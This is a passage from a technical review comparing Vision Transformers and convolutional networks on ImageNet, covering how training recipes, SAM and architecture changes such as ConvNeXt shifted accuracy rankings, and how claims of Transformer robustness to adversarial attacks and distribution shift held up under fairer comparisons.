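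The plain ViT-4GF is an exception to the CNNs' advantage. After 400 epochs its error is 19.6%, at 3.8 minutes per epoch. Linear interpolation between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 gives an error of about 20.2% at the same speed, and the same calculation for RegNetY gives nearly 21%. After 100 epochs, however, ViT-4GF is behind ResNet-50. "Across the board" therefore overstates the CNNs' advantage, which holds at most sizes.

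When models are compared by time per epoch, the results contradict the other conclusion, that the plain Vision Transformer does not outperform a state-of-the-art CNN even with ImageNet-21k pretraining. The plain ViT-36GF has an error of 15.1% at 18.8 minutes, and RegNetY-16GF has 15.6% at 17.9 minutes. The larger RegNetY-32GF reaches 15.0% but takes 35.1 minutes. Xiao and colleagues estimate the noise in such scores at 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the Transformer matches the best CNN in the study in little more than half the time. The plain ViT-18GF has an error of 16.4% at 11.5 minutes, where a line through the RegNetY results gives roughly 17%.

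Measured by operations, the conclusion holds only narrowly. RegNetY-32GF beats the plain ViT-36GF by 0.1 points with 13% fewer operations, and RegNetY-16GF beats ViT-18GF by 0.8 points. The caption of the paper's main chart is more cautious than the text and describes the pretrained plain Vision Transformer as "competitive".

The evidence for the convolutional stem is stronger. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, ViT-36GF with this stem has 14.2% error, 0.8 points lower than RegNetY-32GF, and takes about half as long per epoch. Without the extra data, ViTs with the stem lead only in the middle of the range, and the lead depends on whether models are matched by operations or training time. At about 4 billion operations, RegNetY-4GF beats the ViT by 0.7 points, but at about 4 minutes per epoch the ViT beats ResNet-50 by 2.1 points. At 11.4 minutes, ViT-18GF with the stem has 17.0% error and beats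 ResNets and RegNetYs of similar speed. However, Xiao and colleagues left RegNetZ out of that comparison. RegNetZ-4GF reaches 16.6% error in 12.9 minutes, so the two are about equal.

### What the protocol left unequal

Xiao and colleagues trained and tested all Vision Transformers on images of 224 by 224 pixels, while many of the CNNs used larger sizes that earlier work had optimized. Larger images show more detail but require more operations, which the models' operation counts include. Dollár and colleagues had trained two versions of the CNN RegNetY-4GF for 400 epochs with almost the same number of operations. The version with a searched image size had an error of 17.7%, compared with 18.1% for the one restricted to 224 pixels. The larger images also raised the time per epoch from 6.4 to 7.7 minutes. The gain of about 0.4 points is too small to explain the CNN's lead of 1.7 points over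 the plain ViT-4GF.

The Vision Transformers could also have used larger images. Further training at 384 pixels raised DeiT-B's accuracy by 1.3 points but cut its speed from 291 to 86 images per second.

The CNNs' layer counts and widths had also been tuned more than those of the Vision Transformer, which came largely from BERT, a language model. Dollár and colleagues chose each RegNet by training 32 random designs with a given amount of compute for 100 epochs each and keeping the best. Some of RegNetY's lead may therefore come from this search.

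By contrast, the shared recipe leans toward Transformers, because Xiao and colleagues developed it on plain Vision Transformers. They state that its stronger mixing of images helps Transformers and does not harm CNNs. A comparison with Dollár and colleagues, who trained some of the same CNNs for 400 epochs with a milder recipe, roughly supports the claim about CNNs. Under the shared recipe, error rose from 20.5% to 20.7% for ResNet-50 and from 17.7% to 17.9% for RegNetY-4GF, but fell from 16.9% to 16.6% for RegNetZ-4GF. These changes are small compared with most of the gaps between model families. Xiao and colleagues also tested their models on ImageNet-V2, the separately collected set of images, and found the ranking mostly unchanged.

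A different training method could still change the order. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021, *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*) used an optimizer that favors solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the error. They reported that Vision Transformers trained this way on ImageNet alone beat ResNets of similar size and speed. However, they trained without strong augmentation, and so without much of the modern recipe that had improved ResNet-50 by about 3 points.

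## Stronger training for older networks and for plain Vision Transformers, 2021 to 2022

Between March 2021 and May 2022, several groups took architectures that had lost earlier comparisons, changed them little or not at all, and trained them better. ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1% to 80.4%. ViT-S, a small plain Vision Transformer, rose from 79.8% to 81.4%, after reaching only about 67% with the original Vision Transformer settings. Papers on both sides had therefore been comparing new models with undertrained baselines, and the training recipe alone could account for a reported lead of two or three points in either direction.

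### New recipes for old ResNets

*Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) started with a 200-layer ResNet that scored 79.0% after the standard 90 epochs. Changing only the training recipe raised this to 82.2%. Two small architecture changes, both in common use since 2018, raised it to 83.4%, so the recipe accounted for nearly three quarters of the total gain.

The effects of the individual changes depended on one another. Training for 350 epochs instead of 90 at first lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, because the network overfitted. Label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less than full confidence in the correct category, added 1.3 points. Dropout, which sets random values inside the network to zero, lowered accuracy by 0.3 points until Bello and colleagues weakened the weight decay, which added 1.5 points. In ResNet-50, the same reduction lowered accuracy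 by 1.0 point without other regularization, but raised it by 0.5 points alongside heavier augmentation, label smoothing and dropout. A researcher who tests one setting at a time in an old recipe could therefore reject settings that would help in a stronger one.

Bello and colleagues set aside 2% of the training images and used them to choose their settings, so the 82.2% is not inflated by tuning on the test images. On the set-aside images, where scores run higher, ResNet-50 rose from 79.7% to 82.7%.

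Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with three recipes and left its architecture unchanged. The usual reference score was 76.1% after 90 epochs. The recipes reached 78.1% after 100 epochs, 79.85% after 300 and 80.4% after 600. On four graphics cards, the shortest run took 15 hours and the longest 110. The 100-epoch recipe achieved nearly half of the 4.3-point gain with only 10 more epochs than the reference, and it used smaller training images (160 pixels on a side).

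One ingredient was a different loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. Mixup and CutMix combine two pictures, for example a dog and a car. The usual loss trains the network to divide 100% probability between the two categories. Wightman and colleagues instead trained it to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each category, with both "dog" and "car" counted as correct. The best settings they tried with the usual loss gave 79.3% accuracy after 300 epochs, half a point less than with the new loss. The learning rate mattered more, as an otherwise identical recipe gave only 78.2% with a rate of 0.002 instead of 0.005.

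The 600-epoch recipe also improved other CNNs, raising ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 82.0% and RegNetY-4GF from 79.4% to 81.5%. But EfficientNet-B4 scored lower than with its original recipe (81.6% against 82.9%), and ViT-B scored lower than DeiT-B (80.4% against 81.8%). Wightman and colleagues had not adapted any settings to these networks.

### Two recipes, two winners

To show how much this matters for comparisons, Wightman and colleagues chose ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, which is a ViT-S with about as many weights as ResNet-50. They put considerable effort into finding the best recipe for each, with the number of epochs fixed at 300 and the same batch size. They called the ResNet's recipe A2 and the Transformer's T2. Then they trained both networks with both recipes:

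| Top-1 accuracy (%) | Recipe A2 | Recipe T2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 80.4 |
| Leader | ResNet-50 by 0.3 | DeiT-S by 1.2 |

A laboratory could use either recipe for both networks and truthfully report that it had trained them identically, but the choice of recipe changes which network scores higher. In the table, each network scores best with its own recipe, and DeiT-S is then ahead by 0.5 points. Training both with ResNet-50's recipe lowers DeiT-S by 0.8 points and puts it 0.3 behind, while training both with DeiT-S's recipe lowers ResNet-50 by 0.7 points and widens the DeiT-S lead to 1.2.

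The ResNet's win is the weaker of the two results. The 79.9% comes from a single run of 79.85%, and the average over a hundred seeds was 79.72%, which cuts the lead to about 0.1 points. On ImageNet-V2, DeiT-S leads by 0.2 points with A2, which is within the noise, and by 1.3 with T2. The choice of recipe can therefore turn a clear lead for the Transformer into a tie or a narrow loss.

The schedule has a much larger effect. With the 100-epoch recipe, ResNet-50 leads ViT-S by 4.3 points, 78.1% to 73.8%. With the 600-epoch recipe, which Wightman and colleagues also developed for ResNet-50, ViT-S leads by 0.2 points. In the published baselines, ViT-S led by 3.7 points, 79.8% to 76.1%.

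### A ResNet rebuilt step by step

By 2021 the strongest rivals of CNNs were no longer plain Vision Transformers but hybrids such as Swin. Swin limits attention to windows of 7 by 7 tokens, shifts the windows from one layer to the next, and reduces the size of the token grid in four stages, as CNNs do. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, asked how much of Swin's advantage depended on attention. They changed a ResNet-50 one step at a time until it resembled Swin-T, the smallest Swin model, but never added attention. They trained every version for 300 epochs with the same recipe, close to those of DeiT and Swin, and averaged three runs:

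| Version | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, published | 76.1 | 4.1 |
| With the modern recipe | 78.8 | 4.1 |
| More layers in the third stage | 79.4 | 4.5 |
| Patchify stem | 79.5 | 4.4 |
| Depthwise convolutions | 78.3 | 2.4 |
| Wider layers | 80.5 | 5.3 |
| Inverted bottleneck | 80.6 | 4.6 |
| Depthwise convolution moved to the start of the block | 79.9 | 4.1 |
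| 7×7 filters instead of 3×3 | 80.6 | 4.2 |
| Smoother activation function (GELU) | 80.6 | 4.2 |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.3 | 4.2 |
| Fewer normalization layers | 81.4 | 4.2 |
| Layer normalization | 81.5 | 4.5 |
| Separate downsampling layers (ConvNeXt-T) | 82.0 | 4.5 |
| Swin-T, published | 81.3 | 4.5 |

The training recipe alone added 2.7 points, a little under half of the total gain of 5.8. Without it, the finished CNN would probably have appeared less accurate than Swin.

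Several of the later steps separate two jobs that an ordinary convolution does at once. It mixes neighboring positions in the image, and it mixes channels, the values the network holds at each position. A depthwise convolution applies one small filter to each channel separately, so it mixes only positions, and a 1×1 convolution then mixes the channels. A Transformer divides the work in the same way, with attention mixing positions and the small network after it mixing channels. Depthwise convolutions need far fewer operations than ordinary ones, so Liu and colleagues used more channels, 96 instead of 64 in the first stage.

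The inverted bottleneck also comes from the Transformer block. One 1×1 convolution expands the number of channels fourfold and a second shrinks it again, whereas a ResNet block shrinks it first and then expands it. Moving the depthwise convolution ahead of this expansion lowered accuracy by 0.7 points but reduced the number of operations, and enlarging the filters to 7×7 recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Filters of 9×9 and 11×11 brought no further gain.

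The patchify stem made almost no difference here, though it had hurt the plain Vision Transformers that Xiao and colleagues studied. The patches here are 4 pixels wide instead of 16, and their study had found that smaller patches did less harm.

In a step-by-step account like this one, the effect credited to each step depends on the order. Depthwise convolutions appear to lower accuracy by 1.2 points and wider layers appear to raise it by 2.2, but these figures only make sense together. Some effects, such as that of the patchify stem, are smaller than the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues judged every step by ImageNet accuracy, the same measure they report for the finished model, so chance may slightly inflate the total gain.

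The final ConvNeXt models, which also use weight averaging, beat Swin at every matched size on ImageNet-1k. ConvNeXt-T scored 82.1% against 81.3% for Swin-T at 4.5 billion operations. The next two margins were smaller, 83.1% against 83.0% at 8.7 billion and 83.8% against 83.5% at 15.4 billion. ConvNeXt also led after pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection, with 85.8% against 85.2% at 15.4 billion operations. Speed was nearly equal on a V100 graphics card, but on a newer A100, with a memory layout that suits convolutions, ConvNeXt processed up to 49% more images per second.

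### What it means to catch up by copying

ConvNeXt, a network without attention, reached the same accuracy as Swin with the same number of operations. This undermines one explanation of Swin's success, that attention itself made the difference. The two networks share a training recipe, an arrangement in stages, separate mixing of positions and channels, and sparing use of activation functions and normalization.

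ConvNeXt caught up with Transformers only after adopting ideas that Transformers had made popular. CNN researchers had a decade to combine these elements and did not, and ConvNeXt's designers needed Swin as a template. But Liu and colleagues point out that CNN researchers had already studied each design choice separately, and that Swin had itself borrowed its stages and local windows from CNNs. After so much borrowing in both directions, "CNN against Transformer" became a poor description of what distinguished the best models. Whichever family deserves credit for the ideas, the evidence in early 2022 gave users little reason to insist on attention for ImageNet classification at these sizes.

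Liu and colleagues also tested attention more directly by arranging ConvNeXt blocks like a plain Vision Transformer, with the same 14 by 14 grid at every layer. They adjusted the depth to match the Vision Transformer's number of weights and operations. The small version scored 79.7% against ViT-S's 79.8%, the base version 82.0% against 81.8%, and both large versions 82.6%. Convolutions with 7×7 filters did about as well as attention over the whole image. However, the Vision Transformer scores came from earlier papers, and within three months better training had raised all of them.

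### Sharpness-aware minimization

Chen and colleagues had meanwhile changed the Transformers' optimizer instead of their data augmentation. Their starting point was the shape of the loss, seen as a landscape over all possible values of the weights. Ordinary training looks for a low point. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for a low point whose surroundings are also low. If L(w) is the training loss with weights w, SAM minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of w:

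min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

Suppose a network has a single weight and its loss has two valleys. Near the bottom of each, at a distance d from the lowest point, the loss is 100d² in the narrow valley and 0.1 + d² in the wide one. Ordinary training favors the narrow valley because its lowest loss is 0. SAM favors the wide valley because the highest loss within ρ = 0.1 of the lowest point is 0.11 there, compared with 1.0 in the narrow one. New images shift the loss landscape slightly, and a small shift raises the loss less in a wide valley, so the hope is that a network there will also do well on new images.

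Nobody can compute the exact maximum for millions of weights, so each SAM update uses an approximation:

1. Compute the gradient g, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρ · g/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Go back to w and apply the ordinary optimizer step with the second gradient.

Each update thus needs two gradient computations, which roughly doubles the compute. To check whether this extra compute explained the gain, Chen and colleagues trained Vision Transformers without SAM for 600 epochs instead of 300, but accuracy did not improve.

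They found that the Vision Transformer's landscape was much sharper than the CNN's. The largest curvature at the end of ordinary training was 739 for ViT-B/16 and 180 for ResNet-152. SAM reduced these figures to 21 and 42. Its effect on accuracy was just as uneven:

| Top-1 accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | With SAM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 76.7 | 0.7 |
| ViT-S/16 | 74.4 | 78.1 | 3.7 |
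| ResNet-152 | 78.5 | 79.3 | 0.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.6 | 79.9 | 5.3 |

SAM moved ViT-S/16 from 1.6 points behind ResNet-50 to 1.4 points ahead, and ViT-B/16 from 3.9 points behind ResNet-152 to 0.6 points ahead. The models in each pair run at about the same speed. SAM also made SGD usable for the Vision Transformer, raising ViT-B/16 from 71.5% to 79.1% with that optimizer. This supports the view that much of the plain Vision Transformer's trouble on ImageNet came from optimization, not from limits on what the architecture can represent.

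The evidence that Vision Transformers are better than ResNets is weaker, because Chen and colleagues trained all the networks in the table with only random crops and flips. They trained the ResNets for 90 epochs and the Transformers for 300, and report that longer training barely improved the ResNets. This is to be expected without stronger regularization, since Bello and colleagues found that a longer schedule lowered accuracy until they added it. With Wightman and colleagues' 300-epoch recipe, ResNet-50 scores 79.85%, 1.8 points above ViT-S/16 with SAM.

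Chen and colleagues also tested stronger augmentation. With SAM and augmentation together, ViT-B/16 reached 81.5% and ResNet-152 reached 78.9%. But the retuned settings they list for this test cover the Transformer and MLP-Mixer, a third kind of network, and not the ResNet. Wightman and colleagues got 82.4% from ResNet-152 after strengthening its regularization.

The advantage also depended on training on all of ImageNet. When Chen and colleagues trained with SAM on half of the images, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-152 reached nearly the same accuracy, 75.4% and 75.6%. The ResNet led by 3.5 points with a quarter of the images and by 11.0 points with a tenth.

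### Plain Vision Transformers with ordinary augmentation

Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov (2022) showed in *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k* that the Vision Transformer does not need elaborate regularization on that dataset. Many researchers had thought it did because of its poor early results there. All three had helped to invent the Vision Transformer, and they described its original ImageNet-1k results as an afterthought, meant mainly to show the effect of dataset size.

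"Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k" (2022) reports results for ViT-S/16 trained on 224-pixel images. With the original settings, the model scored 66.8% after 90 epochs and 67.1% after 300, so longer training barely helped. With the paper's changes, it scored 76.5% after 90 epochs, about the same as the classic ResNet-50 baseline, and 80.0% after 300. The 90-epoch run took six and a half hours on a machine with eight TPU cores.

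The changes were modest. Beyer and colleagues added light random distortions and a little mixup, used batches of 1,024 images instead of 4,096, and computed fixed position codes instead of learning them. They also averaged all the tokens at the end, where the original design reads the answer from one extra token. They left out dropout, stochastic depth, CutMix, repeated augmentation, SAM and distillation. To see what each change contributed, they undid one at a time:

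| Top-1 accuracy of ViT-S/16 (%) | 90 epochs | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Without distortions and mixup | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| Batches of 4,096 images | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| Extra token instead of averaging | 75.0 | 78.2 |
| Learned position codes | 75.0 | 79.6 |
| Original settings plus distortions and mixup | 71.6 | 76.1 |
| Original settings | 66.8 | 67.1 |

Augmentation matters most in long runs. Going from 90 to 300 epochs adds 3.5 points with augmentation but only 0.1 without it. Augmentation alone brings the original set-up only to 76.1% at 300 epochs, so the other changes together add 3.9 points. Two of those other changes alter the network slightly, so the gain does not come entirely from the training recipe.

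Beyer and colleagues set aside 1% of the training images for choosing settings, and the improvement carried over to ImageNet-V2, where the 90-epoch score rose from 52.2% to 64.2%. Their 80.0% is 0.2 points above DeiT-S and 0.4 below Wightman and colleagues' tuned version of the same network, and it is useful because it takes only a simple training recipe.

### DeiT III and the rematch with newer designs

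Published scores for larger plain Vision Transformers varied even more. *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (2022) lists results for the same unmodified designs, all trained on ImageNet-1k alone. In 300-epoch runs, ViT-B ranged from 78.7% to 82.3% and ViT-L from 74.0% to 83.0%. ViT-L's nine-point range is larger than the gap between a ResNet-50 from 2015 and ConvNeXt-T.

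In *DeiT III*, Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022) then built a new Transformer recipe from the one Wightman and colleagues had designed for ResNet-50. They kept the yes-or-no loss but replaced the automatically chosen distortions with three simple ones. Each training image is turned gray, blurred or partly inverted in color, with equal probability. Compared with AutoAugment, a set of distortions that an earlier automated search had chosen for CNNs, the three simple distortions raised ViT-B's accuracy from 82.8% to 83.1% but lowered ResNet-50's from 79.7% to 79.4%.

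After 800 epochs, ViT-S reached 81.4% and ViT-B 83.8%, compared with 79.8% and 81.8% for the DeiT versions. ViT-B matched ConvNeXt-B's 83.8% and exceeded Swin-B's 83.5%. It uses more operations than ConvNeXt-B (17.5 billion versus 15.4 billion) but processes more images per second on a V100 graphics card (831 versus 563).

ViT-B matched ConvNeXt-B only by training for longer than the 300 epochs Liu and colleagues used. After 300 epochs, the new recipe gives ViT-B 82.8%, a percentage point behind ConvNeXt-B. That is still above the 82.0% that ConvNeXt blocks in a plain arrangement reached in the same number of epochs. Among the large models, the Vision Transformer reaches 84.1% and the plain ConvNeXt 82.6%. The apparent tie between attention and convolution in the plain arrangement therefore depended on weaker Vision Transformer baselines, though the convolutional versions might also have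 gained from a new recipe.

Touvron and colleagues also trained other Transformers with the new recipe for 400 epochs, without adapting the settings. Swin-B fell from 83.5% to 82.2%, while ViT-B rose from 81.8% to 83.1%. Swin-B had led by 1.7 points in published scores but trailed by 0.9 under the shared recipe, which suits the plain Vision Transformer. Wightman and colleagues had found the same kind of reversal between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, but here both networks use attention. Touvron and colleagues warned that researchers who keep the recipe fixed and adjust the architecture can end up with one that fits that particular recipe.

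Large CNNs remained competitive. EfficientNetV2-L scored 85.7% with 53 billion operations, and the new ViT-L, after further training on 384-pixel images, scored 85.8% with 191 billion. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, the same ViT-L scored 87.7% and ConvNeXt-L scored 87.5%. Liu and colleagues had compared ConvNeXt-L with an earlier ViT-L that scored 86.8%.

The DeiT III recipe was still in use in 2026, when *ViT-5* applied it, with small modifications, to an updated Vision Transformer. *ViT-5* reports 86.0% accuracy on 384-pixel images for the large model. That is 0.2 points above the 85.8% that Touvron and colleagues had already reported for a plain ViT-L at that image size, and 0.3 points above the 85.7% that EfficientNetV2-L had reached on larger images. The paper's own comparison shows a lead of at least half a point because it gives the previous best scores as 85.4% for Vision Transformers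 and 85.5% for CNNs.

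## Whether Vision Transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, 2021 to 2022

By 2022, better training had brought Vision Transformers and CNNs close together in accuracy on ImageNet's ordinary test images. Several 2021 studies also claimed that Transformers make fewer mistakes on altered or unusual images, but many of their comparisons paired models that differed in size, pretraining data or augmentation. When other researchers reduced those differences, Transformers lost most of their advantage against deliberate attacks. Transformers still beat ResNets on unusual images, but newer CNNs without attention mostly caught up.

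### Two kinds of robustness

Adversarial robustness is accuracy on images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. In the most common test, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, and looks for the change δ that solves

max over |δ_i| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)

where x is the image, y its correct label and L the model's loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the solution. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change larger than ε, and repeats; PGD-100 takes 100 steps. AutoAttack combines four attacks. An ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary digital image, and the more standard 4/255 is four levels.

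The second kind is accuracy under distribution shift, where the test images differ from the training images but are not tailored to the model being tested. ImageNet-A contains real photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, at five strengths each. Its score is the mean corruption error (mCE), and lower is better. Stylized-ImageNet replaces an object's texture and keeps its shape. ImageNet-R contains paintings, embroidery and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

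### The early claim and its comparisons

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, reported that Vision Transformers were much more robust to adversarial attacks than convolutional networks. Under AutoAttack with ε = 0.001, ViT-S/16 classified 48.1% of images correctly, compared with 13.2% for a ResNet-50 variant. At ε = 0.01, both scored zero. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, also found Vision Transformers more robust than convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet images.

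The ViT-S/16 in this comparison had 49 million weights and was pretrained on 14 million images, while the ResNet had 25 million weights and was trained only on ImageNet-1k. Pretraining does not explain the gap. Shao and colleagues tested two CNNs pretrained on 100 million and 940 million images, which scored 6.5% and 8.1%, while a distilled DeiT-S with 22 million weights and no extra data scored 43.1%. The remaining possible explanations are the architecture and the rest of the training recipe. Shao and colleagues deliberately used published models that their designers had tuned separately.

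A later revision of the study added ConvNeXt-S, which scored 15.9%. Swin-S, which uses attention, scored only 7.9%. So attention alone does not protect a model against these small changes, although the plain Vision Transformers scored far higher than both.

Early results on shifted data depended heavily on pretraining. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, found that Vision Transformers were generally at least as robust as ResNets after pretraining on large datasets, but weaker than ResNets on corrupted images and renditions after training on ImageNet-1k alone. Their ImageNet-1k Transformers were the original models, trained with the weak 2020 recipe. Paul and Chen (2022), in *Vision Transformers Are Robust Learners*, reported 28.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A for a Vision Transformer, 4.3 times the score of a comparable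 BiT ResNet. As Bhojanapalli and colleagues noted, ImageNet-A is a poor test for that comparison because its collectors chose images that had already fooled a ResNet.

### Adversarial attacks on models of equal size and accuracy

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared DeiT-S (about 22 million weights) with ResNet-50 (about 25 million). They trained both on ImageNet-1k for 100 epochs and got accuracies of 76.8% and 76.9%. At first each network kept its usual optimizer and augmentation. They then applied parts of the Transformer's training and design to the ResNet to see which differences mattered.

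With ordinary training, DeiT-S led by 22.1% to 17.8% under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, far less than the gap in the earlier study. At 4/255 both networks scored zero. Networks need adversarial training to withstand changes of that size, which means learning from images that an attack alters during training. Bai and colleagues trained both networks this way, with these results at 4/255:

| Accuracy (%) after adversarial training | Unaltered images | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
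|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual activation (ReLU) | 66.8 | 32.3 | 26.4 |
| ResNet-50, Transformer's activation (GELU) | 67.4 | 40.3 | 35.5 |
| DeiT-S (GELU) | 66.5 | 40.3 | 35.5 |

Replacing ReLU with GELU in ResNet-50 removed DeiT-S's 9-point lead under AutoAttack. GELU is smooth, while ReLU has a kink at zero that earlier work had found to weaken adversarial training. Bai and colleagues describe the result as a CNN adopting the Transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of the architecture. The training recipes themselves did not transfer between the two models. ResNet-50 failed to train with the Transformer's optimizer, AdamW, and became unstable with its heavy augmentation. DeiT-S did badly with the CNN's recipe, reaching 59.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 31.9% under PGD-100. Its own recipe worked only after the researchers phased in the augmentation over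 the first 10 epochs.

The training recipe explains the gap in robustness to patch attacks, which paste a few textured patches over at most 10% of the image. DeiT-S scored 47.7% against these attacks, and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix, which also pastes patches into images, raised its score to 49.1%, and adding random distortions raised it to 52.4%.

The Transformer's 4-point lead at ε = 0.001 is the one part of the early claim that these experiments do not overturn. It remains unexplained because Bai and colleagues did not repeat that test on an ordinarily trained ResNet with GELU or stronger augmentation. The lead matters little in practice, since an attacker who can change pixels by four brightness levels defeats both networks.

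### What remained on shifted data

The same procedure did not close the gap on shifted data:

| | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| ResNet-50, distilled from DeiT-S | 76.7 | 5.2 | 54.2 | 9.8 |
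| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

The best training recipe for the ResNet kept its usual optimizer, SGD, lowered the learning rate gradually, and added random distortions and mixup. It closed more than half of the robustness gap between the ResNet and DeiT-S on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, and about a third on ImageNet-A, though DeiT-S still led on all three. Bai and colleagues concluded that the recipe is not the key to the gap, which understates its effect.

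They attributed the rest to self-attention, citing two experiments. In the first, distilling DeiT-S into ResNet-50 did not give it the Transformer's robustness, while a DeiT-S distilled from ResNet-50 kept most of its own. In the second, a hybrid that fed the output of a ResNet-18 into a small DeiT beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet. But neither experiment isolates attention, because both swap whole Transformer blocks or whole networks, which also differ from a ResNet in their patches, normalization and activation functions.

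A check with the standard 300-epoch DeiT recipe gave the same ranking. DeiT-S reached 79.9% on ImageNet, about the same as the much larger ResNet-101 at 80.2%. DeiT-S led by 3.2 points on Stylized-ImageNet and 3.0 on ImageNet-C, but by only 1.6 on ImageNet-A.

### Each family with its own recipe

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Always More Robust Than Convolutional Neural Networks?*, had already argued that CNNs could match Transformers given similar pretraining and fine-tuning. Their longer 2022 study, *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, objected to how Bai and colleagues had aligned the training. Cutting DeiT's schedule to 100 epochs and removing some of its regularization lowered its accuracy by about 3 points, so the comparison was of little use to someone choosing the best available model. Pinto, Torr and Dokania instead downloaded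 published models and kept each family's own training recipe. They compared two CNNs, ConvNeXt and BiT, with two Transformers, ViT and Swin, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

| | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | Calibration error (%) | Detection of unfamiliar images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5 | 52.6 | 62.5 | 48.6 | 2.9 | 85.7 |
| Swin-B | 84.7 | 49.7 | 59.6 | 45.1 | 8.4 | 83.7 |
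| ViT-B/16 | 78.0 | 24.2 | 43.2 | 18.2 | 1.4 | 79.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 86.3 | 58.2 | 64.6 | 50.1 | 2.3 | 89.1 |
| Swin-L | 85.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 48.9 | 5.5 | 87.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.4 | 47.1 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 1.8 | 90.6 |

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident should be right 90% of the time. On ordinary images, the plain Vision Transformers had the lowest calibration error and Swin had the highest. On shifted images, the order varied by dataset. For example, Swin-L had the lowest error on ImageNet-A, and ConvNeXt-B had the lowest on ImageNet-V2.

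The last column gives the chance that a model is less certain about a randomly chosen picture of something outside its 1,000 categories than about a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. The test used 2,000 unfamiliar pictures. Earlier papers had used the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many images of each kind there are and which kind counts as positive. On that measure the smallest BiT scored 23.3% and ViT-L/16 64.6%, or 90.2% and 97.9% with the other kind counted as positive. On the table's measure they scored 65.2% and 90.6% either way, and the largest ConvNeXt scored 90.0%, about level with ViT-L/16.

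Pinto and colleagues also tested the idea that attention helps a network focus on better evidence. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that either half was enough to predict the label. When they scrambled the digit, the accuracy of both CNNs and Transformers fell to about 50%, which is chance. When they scrambled the photograph, accuracy stayed above 95%. Both kinds of network had learned to rely on the digit, the easier cue, and ignore the photograph.

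Image preprocessing affected the results as much as the choice of model family. The main tests scaled and cropped all images the same way. With the settings the software library recommended for each model, the accuracy of the largest BiT, a ResNet, rose from 78.2% to 84.5% on ImageNet and from 30.8% to 58.5% on ImageNet-A, almost level with Swin-L. The smallest BiT rose from 11.0% to 26.9% on ImageNet-A, ahead of ViT-B/16. Much of the ResNets' apparent weakness on ImageNet-A therefore came from the test set-up.

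### Weighing the two designs

The objection to the shortened DeiT recipe affects the two results of Bai and colleagues differently. It strengthens their finding on shifted data, because the Transformer did better despite the shorter training, and the 300-epoch check confirms that finding. The tie under adversarial attack is less secure, because a fully trained DeiT-S might have done better.

When each family is trained with its own recipe, the comparison cannot show which part of a model makes it robust, because the models differ in design, size and training together. The published models may also not be the best of their families. The ViT-B/16 in the table scores 78.0%, or 79.4% with 384-pixel images, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues had reported 84.0% for the same design after pretraining on the same collection. The poor ViT-B/16 results therefore reflect that particular set of weights more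 than plain Vision Transformers in general. The comparison of ConvNeXt with Swin is fairer, and ConvNeXt, the CNN, does slightly better in most columns.

Pretraining had a larger effect than the choice of architecture. Without ImageNet-21k pretraining, ConvNeXt-B scored 35.8% on ImageNet-A and Swin-B scored 34.4%. The extra data raised each model's score by 15 to 17 points, while the gap between the two models was 1 to 3 points.

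### CNNs that borrow everything except attention

Two researchers from the 2021 comparison then tested their own explanation in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022). They trained every network of DeiT-S's size with the 300-epoch DeiT recipe, which still favored the Transformer. They gave ResNets three features of Transformers: input patches of 16 by 16 pixels, larger filters to cover a wide area, as attention does, and fewer activation and normalization layers.

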